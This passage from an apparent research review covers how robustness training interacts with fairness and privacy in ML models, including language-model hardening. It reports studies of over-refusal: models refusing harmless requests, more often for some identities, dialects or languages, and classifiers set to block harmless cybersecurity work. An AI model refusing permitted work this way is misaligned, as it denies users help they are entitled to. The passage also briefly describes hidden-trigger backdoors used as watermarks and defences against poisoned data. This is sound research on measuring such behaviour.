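| 0.025 | 70.67% | 15.37 | 9.76 | 73.07% | 14.81 | 1.75 |
| 0.020 | 69.19% | 11.92 | 2.95 | 72.11% | 12.18 | −3.34 |
| 0.015 | 67.30% | 9.17 | −2.74 | 71.09% | 9.59 | −9.79 |
| 0.010 | 65.33% | 6.26 | −8.12 | 69.89% | 7.27 | −14.33 |
| 0.005 | 58.98% | 0.25 | −19.87 | 66.95% | 2.91 | −22.50 |

A budget of 0.015 cut the parity difference about in half and lowered balanced accuracy by 4.59 points in logistic regression and 3.11 points in the small network. Under attack, both models were still more accurate than ordinary ones, which scored 64.12% and 62.75%. On unchanged records, they were less accurate by 7.3 and 4.0 points. With the tightest budget, the logistic regression did worse than the ordinary model even under attack.

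Rivas and Frank did not apply the same parity budget to ordinary training, so their results do not show whether enforcing parity reduces accuracy more in a robust model than in an ordinary one.

### Why the favoured group changed

As the parity budget tightened, the models went from recognising high-earning men more often to recognising high-earning women more often. The cause is the income gap in the data. The published rates imply that about 31% of the men and 11% of the women were high earners. Rivas and Frank show that the parity difference always equals the sum of three parts:

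> parity difference = π₀ · (equal-opportunity difference) + (1 − π₀) · (F₀ − F₁) + (π₀ − π₁) · (T₁ − F₁)

Here, π₀ and π₁ are the shares of men and women who are high earners. T₁ is the share of high-earning women predicted "high", and F₀ and F₁ are the shares of low-earning men and women predicted "high". For model A in the first table, the parts are 3.0, 5.4 and 9.6 points, which add up to 18.

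The last part reflects the income gap. It is positive when men are more often high earners and the model predicts "high" more often for high-earning women than for low-earning ones. The parity difference can then be 0 only if at least one of the other parts is negative, which means the model favours women over men with similar actual incomes. In model B, the parts are −9.0, −3.2 and 12.2 points.

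In logistic regression on unchanged records, the equal-opportunity difference was 17.32 points in men's favour. With a budget of 0.015, the share of high-earning women recognised rose by 4.54 points and the share of high-earning men recognised fell by 15.75. The difference reversed, to about 3 points in women's favour, because this relative shift of about 20.3 points was larger than the original difference.

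Most of the improvement in parity came from giving men fewer positive decisions. The share of men predicted "high" fell from 24.86% to 16.47%, while the share of women rose only from 6.38% to 7.33%. Critics of fairness rules call this levelling down. If a positive decision meant a loan, the gap would shrink mainly because men lost loans, and few women would gain one.

The exact point of reversal is uncertain. The average changed sign for both models at every attack strength, but when the researchers followed each seed separately, only 18 of 24 paths changed sign between the loosest and tightest budgets. An average near 0 also doesn't mean a model is fair, since individual runs differed by several points in either direction.

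### Robust training and misleading correlations

Robust training may also harm a group by making a model rely on spurious features, which are clues that do not apply to that group. For example, in the image collection Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. A network that relies on the background will do well on average but misclassify many land birds photographed near water.

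Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that robust training often increases reliance on spurious features, even though earlier work had blamed adversarial examples on those features. This happens because an attacker with a limited budget must spread it more thinly when a model uses more features.

Their formula for a linear model illustrates this. Suppose a bird's shape and its background carry nearly the same signal. A model can give the shape a weight of 1, or the shape and the background weights of 0.5 each. An attacker whose total change is limited to ε can move the shape-only model's output by up to ε, but the mixed model's output by only √(0.5² + 0.5²) · ε, or about 0.71ε. Adversarial training therefore favours the mixed model, although the background is irrelevant to what the bird is.

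Image experiments usually limit the change to each feature separately, so the attacker can change both features by the full ε. The output then moves by ε in either model, and using the background gives no advantage. Using it does help if the background feature varies on a larger scale. If its values are three times as large, it needs only a third of the weight to have the same effect, so the attacker can move the output of a background-only model by only a third as much.

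Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained networks on five image benchmarks, including Waterbirds. The networks relied on backgrounds more than ordinary ones did, especially when training limited the total change to an image rather than the change to each pixel. On a large ImageNet-based dataset, however, networks trained with the per-pixel limit stayed sensitive to the main object. The researchers attribute this to the dataset's variety, which weakens the link between objects and backgrounds.

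*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, January 2026) identifies conditions under which robust training can help. The researchers created artificial data with one feature that always indicates the right answer (the core feature) and one that usually does (the spurious feature). They varied how often the spurious feature was right and how easy each feature was to learn. They trained one classifier on clean data and a second on data perturbed to make the first misclassify it, and tested both on data in which the spurious feature was right half the time.

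When the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to learn, perturbations lowered accuracy on the balanced test. When the correlation was moderate, perturbations with a separate limit on each feature often raised that accuracy. They could also raise it when the correlation was very strong, if the core feature was easier to learn. Perturbations with a limit on the total change did not reliably raise it. Standard adversarial training gave similar results.

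These conditions are hard to check in real images because nobody has a good way to measure how easy each feature is to learn. The results also come from linear classifiers and data with only two features. Still, they are a reason not to assume that robust training always strengthens misleading correlations.

A clue is most dangerous to people when it works for the majority but not for a smaller group. Moayeri and colleagues mention pneumonia-detection networks that relied on markers specific to one hospital and did poorly at others. If robust training strengthened reliance on such a clue, patients elsewhere would receive worse diagnoses. But their 2022 experiments measured reliance on image backgrounds, not outcomes for demographic groups.

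### Evidence that bias can fall

Some researchers use robust training to make models fairer. *Fast And Fair* (2023), a research poster, gives an artificial example with two features in which robust training cut the parity difference from 15.2 to 2.5 points but lowered test accuracy from 78.0% to 73.0%. *Fast & Fair* (2024) reports improvements with a linear model on several artificial and real datasets. A lower parity difference is not always a benefit, since a model that gives everyone the same decision has none. The loss of accuracy therefore matters when judging these results.

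*Does Robustness Improve Fairness?* (2021) studied text classifiers trained to give the same answer even when someone replaces words in the input. This training, which came with a proof of robustness, improved both equal opportunity and equalised odds, and the researchers could combine it with other methods for reducing bias. *On the Effects of Fairness to Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) instead analyses cases in which making a model fairer makes it easier to attack.

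The clearest benefit of robust training so far is that it can stop an attack from widening a parity difference, while the clearest harm is a wider equal-opportunity difference. The detailed figures for both come from two small models and one old income dataset that records sex as binary. The evidence on race comes from age-prediction networks that were not robustly trained, so it doesn't show whether robust training would have widened or narrowed the gap.

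## Do language models show the same side effects?

Hardening a language model, or training it to resist attacks, can make it refuse more harmless requests, but it doesn't always. In an October 2026 experiment, further safety training raised one model's refusals of harmless requests from 2.7% to 19.8% and cut another's from 23.2% to 6.0%. There is less evidence on bias. Many studies find that refusals and moderation errors differ between groups, but few compare a model before and after hardening. In the most direct comparison, which used text classifiers, hardening narrowed the gaps between groups. No published study appears to compare privacy before and after hardening.

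### Robustness without a perturbation budget

For images, the perturbation budget defines which changes are small enough for a model to ignore. Text has no agreed equivalent, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while two requests with no words in common can mean the same thing. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a robust detector of harmful posts as one that classifies every wording of the same message the same way. Its defence uses a language model to reword a post several times, then combines the detector's classifications of all the versions.

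Chatbots are harder to defend than image classifiers because an attacker may write anything. Rando and colleagues point out that an attack on an image classifier only makes sense relative to the original image, since replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack. A chatbot, however, should not produce harmful content for any input, so its defence has to recognise a harmful request however someone words it. A model that refused every request would block all the harmful ones but be useless, so researchers also have to measure how often a model refuses requests it should answer.

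### How refusal spreads to harmless requests

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a programmer's question about stopping a running program. A model trained to refuse more harmful requests may also start to refuse this one because of the word "kill". This resembles excessive invariance, since the model refuses both the harmful requests and this harmless one, although the correct responses differ.

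Researchers call this over-refusal and measure it with harmless prompts that look harmful:

> over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused / all harmless requests

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 models with public weights refused harmless prompts and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.032). On OR-Bench, a standard test, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of harmful ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% and gave unsafe answers to 29.71%. Those two results suggest a trade-off, but both rates were low for Qwen-2.5-7B (0.80% and 0.16%) and high for Airavata-7B (40.70% and 11.70%).

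So a model can be safe without refusing many harmless requests. But the 21 models differ in many ways besides hardening, and a developer can't predict from the lack of correlation what hardening will do to a particular model.

### Over-refusal in recent models

Over-refusal is now rare in some leading models, at least on the usual tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the six models it covers have nearly saturated the classic over-refusal tests. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on an Anthropic report, gives refusal rates on harmless requests for three models from 2025: 0.23% for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5.

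Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, describes one model with two levels of safeguards. The model itself rarely over-refused. Fable 5.1 also has separate classifiers that block risky exchanges, which Anthropic knowingly set to block some harmless cybersecurity work as a safety margin. A test of the model alone would miss these refusals. Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 5, released in June, refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but over-refused more. The two versions differ in other ways too, so the comparison is weak evidence about hardening.

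Newer tests still produce high rates. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) made harmless requests in 60 languages by taking harmful ones and replacing only the words that made them harmful. They also put harmless requests inside wording typical of jailbreaks.

| Model | Unsafe answers to translated harmful requests | Harmless requests refused | Harmless requests refused, jailbreak-style wording |
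|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.4% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4% | 31.8% | 56.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.2% | 3.2% | 13.2% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 13.7% | 4.6% | 16.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 1.9% | 25.1% | 8.7% |

Four of the five models refused far more when the wording looked like an attack, which suggests that they react partly to the form of a request. The true rates are probably lower, since safety experts who speak the languages accepted only 65% of the "harmless" labels in a sample. They often rejected a label because the softened request still seemed harmful to them.

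### Over-refusal before and after hardening

Neuwinger and colleagues also trained four models further, in two stages, and tested them before and after. In the first stage, the models learned from refusals of harmful requests in many wordings and languages, answers to matching harmless requests, and ordinary instructions. In the second, called preference optimisation, they learned from pairs of their own answers, one better than the other. The table shows results on requests the researchers kept out of training.

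| Model | Unsafe answers: before | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | Harmless requests refused: before | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 23.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |

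The first stage raised over-refusal in three of the four models, and the second lowered it in all four. Only Olmo ended with much more over-refusal than it started with. At first it had refused very few harmless requests, but it had also given unsafe answers to more than a fifth of the harmful ones.

The result also depends on the test. On OR-Bench, Olmo's over-refusal fell slightly, from 52.5% to 49.8%, while Llama's rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. The researchers' judge model considered about 20% of the OR-Bench prompts harmful, so some of those refusals were correct. All four models had already been through instruction training, so the experiment compares more hardening with less and has no unhardened baseline.

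Other evidence is less complete. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports over-refusal rates from 16.5% to 39.5% for Llama-3-8B under five safety-training methods, so the choice of method matters. But it gives no rate for an unhardened version, so we can't tell how much over-refusal hardening added. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that a model did not become overly conservative after training aimed at the parts that carry safety behaviour between languages.

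### Differences between languages

A developer who hardens a model mainly in English may leave speakers of other languages less protected. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tested this with controlled training runs in 12 European languages. Training in English alone was not enough to make the models safe in the other languages, even for the same kinds of harm.

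The side effects may also differ by language. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi, but this result comes from the finished model and doesn't show what its safety training changed.

In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) made the comparison directly, but for safety training in general, not specifically for hardening against attacks. They compared four large models with copies whose refusals they had disabled, using harmless but sensitive-looking prompts in six languages. Their "safety cost" is the share of prompts for which a judge model found the altered copy's answer more helpful than the original's. On two of the three test sets, most of these cases involved less informative or less accurate answers from the original model, rather than refusals.

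Whether English speakers or speakers of other languages lose more from safety training depends on how the developer trained the model. The researchers conclude that speakers of other languages consistently lose more. This is true for most of the languages in Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3, but English speakers lost more in the researchers' best-controlled experiment. They trained two versions of Qwen3-8B on the same data, except that one received 20,000 English safety examples and the other received 20,000 ordinary ones. The loss from safety training was 57.9% in English and between 39.5% and 43.8% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. The released Qwen3-32B also had its largest loss in English. The researchers think Qwen3's safety training often fails to take effect in other languages, so their speakers get fewer needless refusals but also less protection.

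### Refusals by identity and dialect

Models also refuse harmless requests at different rates depending on the group they mention. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latino people, compared with 8.61% overall. One related model refused to respond to a person who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Protection against harmful prompts also varies by group. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that refuses to list stereotypes about Mexican people but lists stereotypes about French people.

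The user's identity can also affect refusals. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Gemma-3-12B to complete 2,219 sentences on sensitive subjects. When users said they were Black men, the refusal rate was 7.5 percentage points higher than when they said they were white men. The rate was far lower when the request was in African American English and stated no identity. The researchers conclude that dialect bypasses the model's safety filters.

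Their counts support a simpler explanation for most of that drop, which is that the requests left out the user's description of himself. The model failed to complete the sentence, without openly refusing, 630 times for users who said they were Black. When users stated no identity, it failed 116 times for requests in African American English and 95 times for requests in standard English. About 98% of all the failures were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, so some may reflect confusion rather than caution. The gap between Black and white users remains in either case.

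In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues instead told 16 models to adopt an identity and then rate texts for offensiveness or politeness. On average, the models refused 14.67% of requests with a Black persona, 12.34% with a white one and 4.24% with an able-bodied one. In the offensiveness task, the refusal rate fell from 87.36% in Llama 2 13B to 0.10% in the later Llama 3.2 3B, but rose from 0.19% in Gemma 7B to 13.18% in Gemma 2 9B.

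None of these four studies compares a hardened model with an unhardened version of the same model. They show that refusals are unequal, but the cause could be the original training text, the safety training or something else.

### What hardening does to moderation errors

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that the classifiers platforms use to decide which posts to remove can be up to twice as likely to call a post offensive when its author writes in African American English. The paper attributes this to the classifiers' reliance on vocabulary and surface form. Hardening classifiers against adversarial inputs could worsen this bias if it taught them to flag anything that resembles abuse, or reduce it if it taught them to ignore irrelevant wording.

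*Does Robustness Improve Fairness?* tested this in 2021 by comparing unhardened classifiers with ones hardened against word substitutions. The researchers checked for unequal errors on comments that mentioned different genders or sexual orientations:

> gap score = sum over groups of ( |group's false-positive rate − overall rate| + |group's true-positive rate − overall rate| )

A score of 0 means error rates are equal. For detecting toxic comments, hardening cut the score from 0.508 to 0.184 in a small network and from 0.553 to 0.286 in BERT, a larger language model. For predicting occupations from biographies, a similar score based only on true positives fell much less, from 0.131 to 0.127 in the small network and from 0.148 to 0.134 in BERT. It fell further, to 0.104 and 0.097, when the researchers also trained the classifiers to ignore swaps such as "he" for "she".

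This suggests that invariance to wording reduces bias when the ignored words reveal a person's group but don't affect the right answer. However, a classifier that flagged nothing would also have a gap score of 0, so part of the improvement could come from flagging fewer comments about every group. The small network also became slightly worse at ranking toxic comments above harmless ones.

The experiment did not cover dialect. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to disregard signs of African American English. This substantially reduced false alarms on text in that dialect, with little effect on the classifier's ability to detect hate speech. They call their method adversarial training, but no attacker alters the text, so the study doesn't test the effects of hardening a model against attacks.

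### Privacy after hardening

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) showed that language models memorise and reveal individual training examples. *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) found strong memorisation in models that learn by filling in missing words. Membership inference, which means working out whether a text was in the training data, is a separate risk from extracting the text itself. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) explains that limiting what an attacker can infer about membership does not by itself stop a model from repeating a memorised passage, which may also have come from another source.

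Neither early study tested hardening, and no published work appears to compare membership leakage or memorisation in hardened and unhardened versions of the same text model. The comparison would be difficult for a large chatbot. Rando and colleagues note that developers rarely publish the training data and that the same content may appear in it many times. This makes it hard to check an attacker's guess about whether a text was in the training set, because a text that the developer left out may still have a near-copy in the data.

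The results for images are a poor guide to language models. An image network leaks more after adversarial training because the developer trains it on altered versions of the private images. Developers often harden a chatbot after its main training, using a separate set of requests, as Neuwinger and colleagues did, so the hardening need not revisit the private text. It might even teach the model to refuse to repeat private text without erasing it from the model's memory. More leakage is plausible in a text classifier hardened on its own training records, which is closer to the image case. Researchers could test this by training two classifiers on the same records, hardening only one, and running the same membership attack on both.

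## How do developers weigh robustness against privacy and bias?

Developers do not yet have a reliable way to make a model robust, private and fair at the same time. Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about any one person, but it tends to lower accuracy most for small groups. It can also make a model easier to attack. In a 2022 experiment, robust accuracy after private training ranged from 27% to 81% depending on one setting. Developers are expected to address robustness, privacy and bias under the EU AI Act and US guidance, but they must decide for themselves how much of one to give up for another.

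### What differential privacy guarantees

Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models. Differential privacy therefore limits how much one person's record can change the chance of each result. It compares that chance on two datasets that differ in one record:

> chance of the result with the record ≤ e^b × (chance of the result without it) + d

The limit also holds with the two datasets swapped. The number b is the privacy budget, and a smaller b means more privacy. The number d is a small allowance for failure, often about 1 in 100,000. Papers usually write b and d as ε and δ, which are also the letters they use for the perturbation budget and the change to an image.

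If b = 2 and we ignore d, an attacker who guesses whether a record was in the training data, when both cases are equally likely, can be right at most e^b/(1 + e^b) of the time, or 88%, which is a weak limit. A developer would need b to be about 0.3 to lower the limit to 57%, the accuracy that Song and colleagues' attack reached on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

But b = 2 protects people much better against confident identification. An attacker who wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can correctly flag at most about 0.74% of members. At the same false-alarm rate, the LiRA attack found 23.78% of the training members of a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network.

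The standard way to train a network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Ordinary training averages the gradients of a small batch of records and moves the weights accordingly. DP-SGD first clips each record's gradient, which means shrinking it to a maximum length C if it is longer. It then adds random noise to the sum:

> new θ = θ − (learning rate / batch size) × (sum of clipped gradients + noise)

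Clipping limits how much one record can contribute, and added noise hides what remains. Every training step uses some of the privacy budget, so longer training requires more noise or a larger budget.

### Does private training make a model easier to attack?

Early experiments suggested that training with differential privacy makes networks less robust. In *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) trained two networks of the same design on MNIST, one normally and one with DP-SGD. They set the clipping bound C, which limits the size of each record's gradient, to 1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 1.3 to the gradient for each weight. The noise on a single weight was therefore often larger than the most one record could contribute to the gradient across all weights. The privacy budget was below 5. Neither network received adversarial training.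 The table shows their accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack.

| Perturbation budget | Ordinary training | Private training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.14% | 96.53% |
| 0.1 | 80.44% | 60.89% |
| 0.2 | 10.15% | 4.36% |
| 0.3 | 1.00% | 0.23% |

The private network was less accurate than the ordinary one, by 2.6 percentage points without an attack and by 19.6 points under the weakest attack. It was also less robust to disturbances that weren't designed to fool it. Simulated fog lowered its accuracy to 27%, compared with 92% for the ordinary network. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) covers a wider range of settings and also reports that more noise tends to make networks less robust, especially when C is large.

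Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, disagree. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with a privacy budget of 2 and varied the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. They then attacked the classifiers with 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) at a perturbation budget of 2/255.

| Training | Learning rate chosen for | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
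|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Robust accuracy | 89.45% | 81.03% |
| Private | Clean accuracy | 92.70% | 26.97% |
| Ordinary | Robust accuracy | 94.31% | 79.57% |
| Ordinary | Clean accuracy | 94.60% | 55.87% |

If a developer tunes both models for clean accuracy, as most do, the private one is far less robust. If the developer tunes both for robustness, the private model is 1.5 points more robust, but clean accuracy falls by almost five points. Bu and Zhang also report much larger advantages for private training, such as 16 points at a budget of 4/255 with a network pretrained on public images. The table suggests that these comparisons depend heavily on how the researchers tuned the ordinary model.

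Measured robustness also depends on the attack used to test it. Badly chosen settings for private training can cause gradient masking, in which a network's gradients stop pointing toward the changes that would fool it. PGD, which follows these gradients, then fails, but the adversarial examples still exist and other attacks can find them.

Bu and Zhang use Xu and colleagues' example of class-wise disparity, which has one compact class and one spread-out class, to explain why private training could improve robustness. In ordinary training, the spread-out class produces larger gradients, which shift the decision threshold in its favour. If the clipping norm C is very small, clipping gives every record equal influence, and the threshold can end up closer to where robust training would put it. In this example, that change makes the classifier more robust but also raises the error rate of the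 spread-out class, which is the harder one to classify.

The noise added to protect privacy can make a model less robust. In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, Xu and Chen (2026) prove that a simple network learns patterns from the random noise itself. These patterns are unrelated to the classes, and an attacker can exploit them. The additional error under attack grows with the amount of noise, the number of input features and the square root of the number of training steps.

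Clipping and noise are hard to separate in experiments. Tursynbek and colleagues found that lowering the clipping threshold C while keeping the noise the same made networks less robust, which seems to contradict Bu and Zhang. But shrinking the gradients without shrinking the noise also gives the network less useful information at each step. The evidence so far suggests that private training need not make a model easier to attack, but that a developer who never tests for robustness may well end up with a fragile model.

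### Accuracy for small groups

Private training has a more consistent effect on small groups. Cresswell (2025) explains in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* that the main cause is clipping. A model makes larger errors on groups it has seen less often, so their records produce larger gradients, which in ordinary training help the model improve on those groups. If a typical record has a gradient of length 0.5 in a large group and 5 in a small group, the small-group record has ten times the influence. Clipping with a limit of C = 1 shortens the longer gradient to 1, so that record has only twice the influence.

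The noise added for privacy adds to the problem. In Xu and Chen's analysis, the error it causes depends on how strong a group's distinguishing features are relative to the noise, and on the group's share of the data. Suppose two classes are equally common, and in each class 90% of examples have a common feature and 10% have a rare one of equal strength. Each group with the common feature then makes up 45% of the data, and each group with the rare feature makes up 5%. Xu and Chen's limit on the error from privacy noise is nine times as high for the rare groups.

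Pretraining on public data can help, because the network then has less to learn from the private records. But Xu and Chen show that this benefit shrinks as the features in the public data differ more from those in the private data, and they may differ particularly for rare groups.

A gap in accuracy does not translate directly into a gap in decisions. In *FAIRPLAI* (2025), the demographic parity difference on COMPAS, a set of US criminal records used to predict reoffending, was 24 percentage points under strict privacy and 7 points with a privacy budget of 10. On Adult, the census data from the income experiments, it stayed between 16 and 22 points across the reported budgets. The effect of privacy on decisions therefore has to be measured for each dataset.

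Small groups may also need privacy most, because their records are unusual and easier to identify. Cresswell notes that removing a vulnerable group from the training data does not solve the problem, because another group then becomes the most vulnerable.

### Using the mathematics of privacy to prove robustness

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains how the mathematics of differential privacy can also prove that a classifier is robust. The image takes the place of the dataset, and images that differ by a small amount take the place of datasets that differ in one record. The developer adds random noise so that no small change to the image can alter any class's average score by more than a factor of e^b.

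With b = 0.5, this factor is about 1.65. If a network gives "cat" an average score of 0.70 and "dog" 0.20, an attacker can lower "cat" only to 0.42 and raise "dog" only to 0.33. The answer stays "cat", which proves robustness for that image. If "dog" had started at 0.28, an attacker could have raised it to 0.46, above the 0.42 for "cat", and the proof would fail. More noise strengthens the guarantee, but too much destroys the information that distinguishes the classes.

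Adversarial training can strengthen a certified defence that uses differential privacy. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that it raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8.30 and 10.70 percentage points at two attack sizes. The improvement appeared only when the networks being compared had received the same amount of training. Compared with an earlier reference result, adversarial training had seemed harmful.

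Bu and Zhang point out that, despite its name, a defence of this kind applies the mathematics of privacy to each pixel and guarantees nothing about any person's record in the training data. A developer who wants both robustness and privacy has to combine this kind of proof with DP-SGD. *Augment then Smooth* (2023) describes one way to do so. The method trains on several altered copies of each record and averages their gradients before clipping, so that all the copies together count as one record. This takes more computation, because DP-SGD already has to compute a separate gradient for every record and the copies multiply that work.

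### How one defence changes other risks

*SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) surveys how defending a model against one risk affects the others. The table gives its conclusions for three defences. Fairness training adds a term to the training loss that penalises unequal treatment of groups.

| Defence | Adversarial examples | Membership inference | Gaps between classes or groups |
|---|---|---|---|
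| Adversarial training | Less effective | More effective | Wider |
| Differential privacy | More effective in most studies | Less effective | Wider |
| Fairness training | More effective | More effective | Narrower |

Each defence reduces the risk it targets and tends to increase the other two. Fairness training tends to weaken privacy and robustness because it makes a model give more weight to small groups, often by memorising some of their records. The decision boundary then lies closer to those records, so smaller changes can push them across it. Cresswell adds that fairness training can make standard membership attacks less successful, but it makes attacks that account for a person's group more successful.

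The survey also lists distribution inference as a risk to a group's privacy. In this attack, an attacker tries to learn a fact about the whole training set, such as the share of women in it. Adversarial training makes this easier because robust features tend to reveal such facts.

Duddu and colleagues propose that overfitting and memorisation cause most of these side effects. They list factors that influence one or both, such as the size of the network, the number of rare classes, and how differently the model behaves on records inside and outside the training set. To predict a side effect, a developer looks for a factor that the defence changes and the risk depends on. For example, adversarial training makes a model behave more differently on its training records than on other records. Membership inference relies on that difference, so a developer would predict more leakage.

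This prediction is correct, but the method leaves a lot to judgement. Adversarial training and membership inference share six factors, of which four point to less leakage and two point to more. One of the four is that robust networks keep most training records farther from the decision boundary. The method gives the right answer because the researchers treat the difference in behaviour as the most important factor for this attack. An expert could make that choice more easily for a known side effect than for a new one.

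The account also fits membership inference better than reconstruction, since attackers have recovered faces from a network that never received most of the pixels, and robust accuracy was a useful predictor of reconstruction rates. For bias, the main factor that adversarial training and discrimination share is the number of rare classes, but Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that records from a rare class may not belong to a minority group. They also say that their framework identifies correlations, not causes.

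One of two new predictions tested using the framework was that fairness training would make it harder to infer a person's private details from the model's answer. On census data with ten fields, the attacker's error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, while the model's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 78.0%. With 20 or 30 fields, fairness training made almost no difference to the attack.

### Predicting which defences conflict

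A developer who uses several defences together also needs to know whether one will undo another. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, offer a quick way to predict this without training any models. It asks up to three questions about a pair of defences:

- Does the developer apply both at the same stage (before, during or after training)? If so, they conflict when the later one changes the whole model or dataset, because it can overwrite the earlier one.
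- If they belong to different stages, does the earlier defence depend on a weakness in the model? If not, the method predicts no conflict.
- If it does, does the later defence remove that weakness? If so, they conflict.

For example, a developer may teach a model to give a secret wrong answer whenever an image contains a white square, and use this watermark to prove ownership. The watermark depends on the model's ability to learn hidden triggers. A later defence against poisoned training data removes such triggers, including the watermark's.

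The researchers scored the method by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on pairs of defences that work together and its accuracy on pairs that conflict. It scored 90% on eight pairs from earlier studies and 81% on 30 new pairs they tested themselves. A simpler rule, which allows any two defences from different stages, scored 40% and 36% on the same two sets. Better settings removed one of the conflicts the method had missed, which raised its score on the new pairs to 86%.

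Balanced accuracy obscures the method's weakness at finding conflicts. Among the 30 new pairs, it was right about all 22 that worked together but found only five of the eight that conflicted. All five involved a watermark and a defence against poisoned data. One of the three it missed was adversarial training followed by pruning, which removes some of a network's weights to get rid of hidden triggers. On UTKFace, pruning cut the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 37% to 0%.

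The 30 pairs the researchers tested did not include the ones that matter most for robustness, privacy and bias. Adversarial training, DP-SGD and fairness training all take place during training, and the researchers left out the ten pairs in which both defences are applied at that stage. The method would predict a conflict for each of them, but nobody has checked those predictions. The researchers also tested five combinations of three defences, but none included more than one of adversarial training, DP-SGD and fairness training.

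Each defence was measured separately on the same task, deciding from a UTKFace photograph whether a person was under 30. Fairness was measured as the gap in error rates between men and women.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Result on the defence's own measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.28% | Not applicable |
| Adversarial training | 73.38% | Robust accuracy rose from 0% to 37.38% |
| DP-SGD | 74.07% | Privacy budget of 2.89 |
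| Fairness training | 76.85% | Gap between men and women fell from 28.10 to 10.89 points |

Each defence lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 points. The researchers did not report how adversarial training changed the gap between men and women, or how fairness training changed robust accuracy, which are the results a developer would most want to know.

Other researchers have built combined methods, which change the training loss to cover two goals at once. For example, Rivas and Frank added a parity budget to adversarial training. Many similar methods combine privacy with fairness, but Duddu and colleagues cite proofs in their 2024 survey that a private classifier with two possible answers cannot be both accurate and perfectly fair. Approximate fairness is still possible. They also note that combined methods usually give up some of each goal and that researchers have struggled to extend them beyond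 two goals.

### What laws and guidance ask of developers

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures against adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks, a term that plausibly includes membership inference and model inversion. The article sets no numerical thresholds and gives no rule for cases where a defense against adversarial examples makes confidentiality attacks easier.

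The Act deals with bias mainly in Article 10, which requires developers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Examining the data would not reveal a bias that comes from the training method, such as the gap between cats and cars in CIFAR-10. Article 13 is more useful here because it requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe, when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

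Article 9 comes closest to addressing the trade-offs. Under it, developers must consider how the Act's requirements interact when applied together and find an appropriate balance, but they decide what that balance is.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) discusses the conflict more openly in its voluntary guidance. In its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), NIST lists privacy, fairness, and security and resilience among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and warns that improving each one separately is not enough. It asks organisations to make trade-offs that are transparent, justifiable and suited to the context. In its 2025 report on adversarial machine learning, NIST says that a system optimised for robustness may be less accurate and less fair, and that organisations will usually have to decide which property to prioritise. Its 2024 profile for generative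 AI treats data privacy, harmful bias and information security as separate risks and suggests actions for each.

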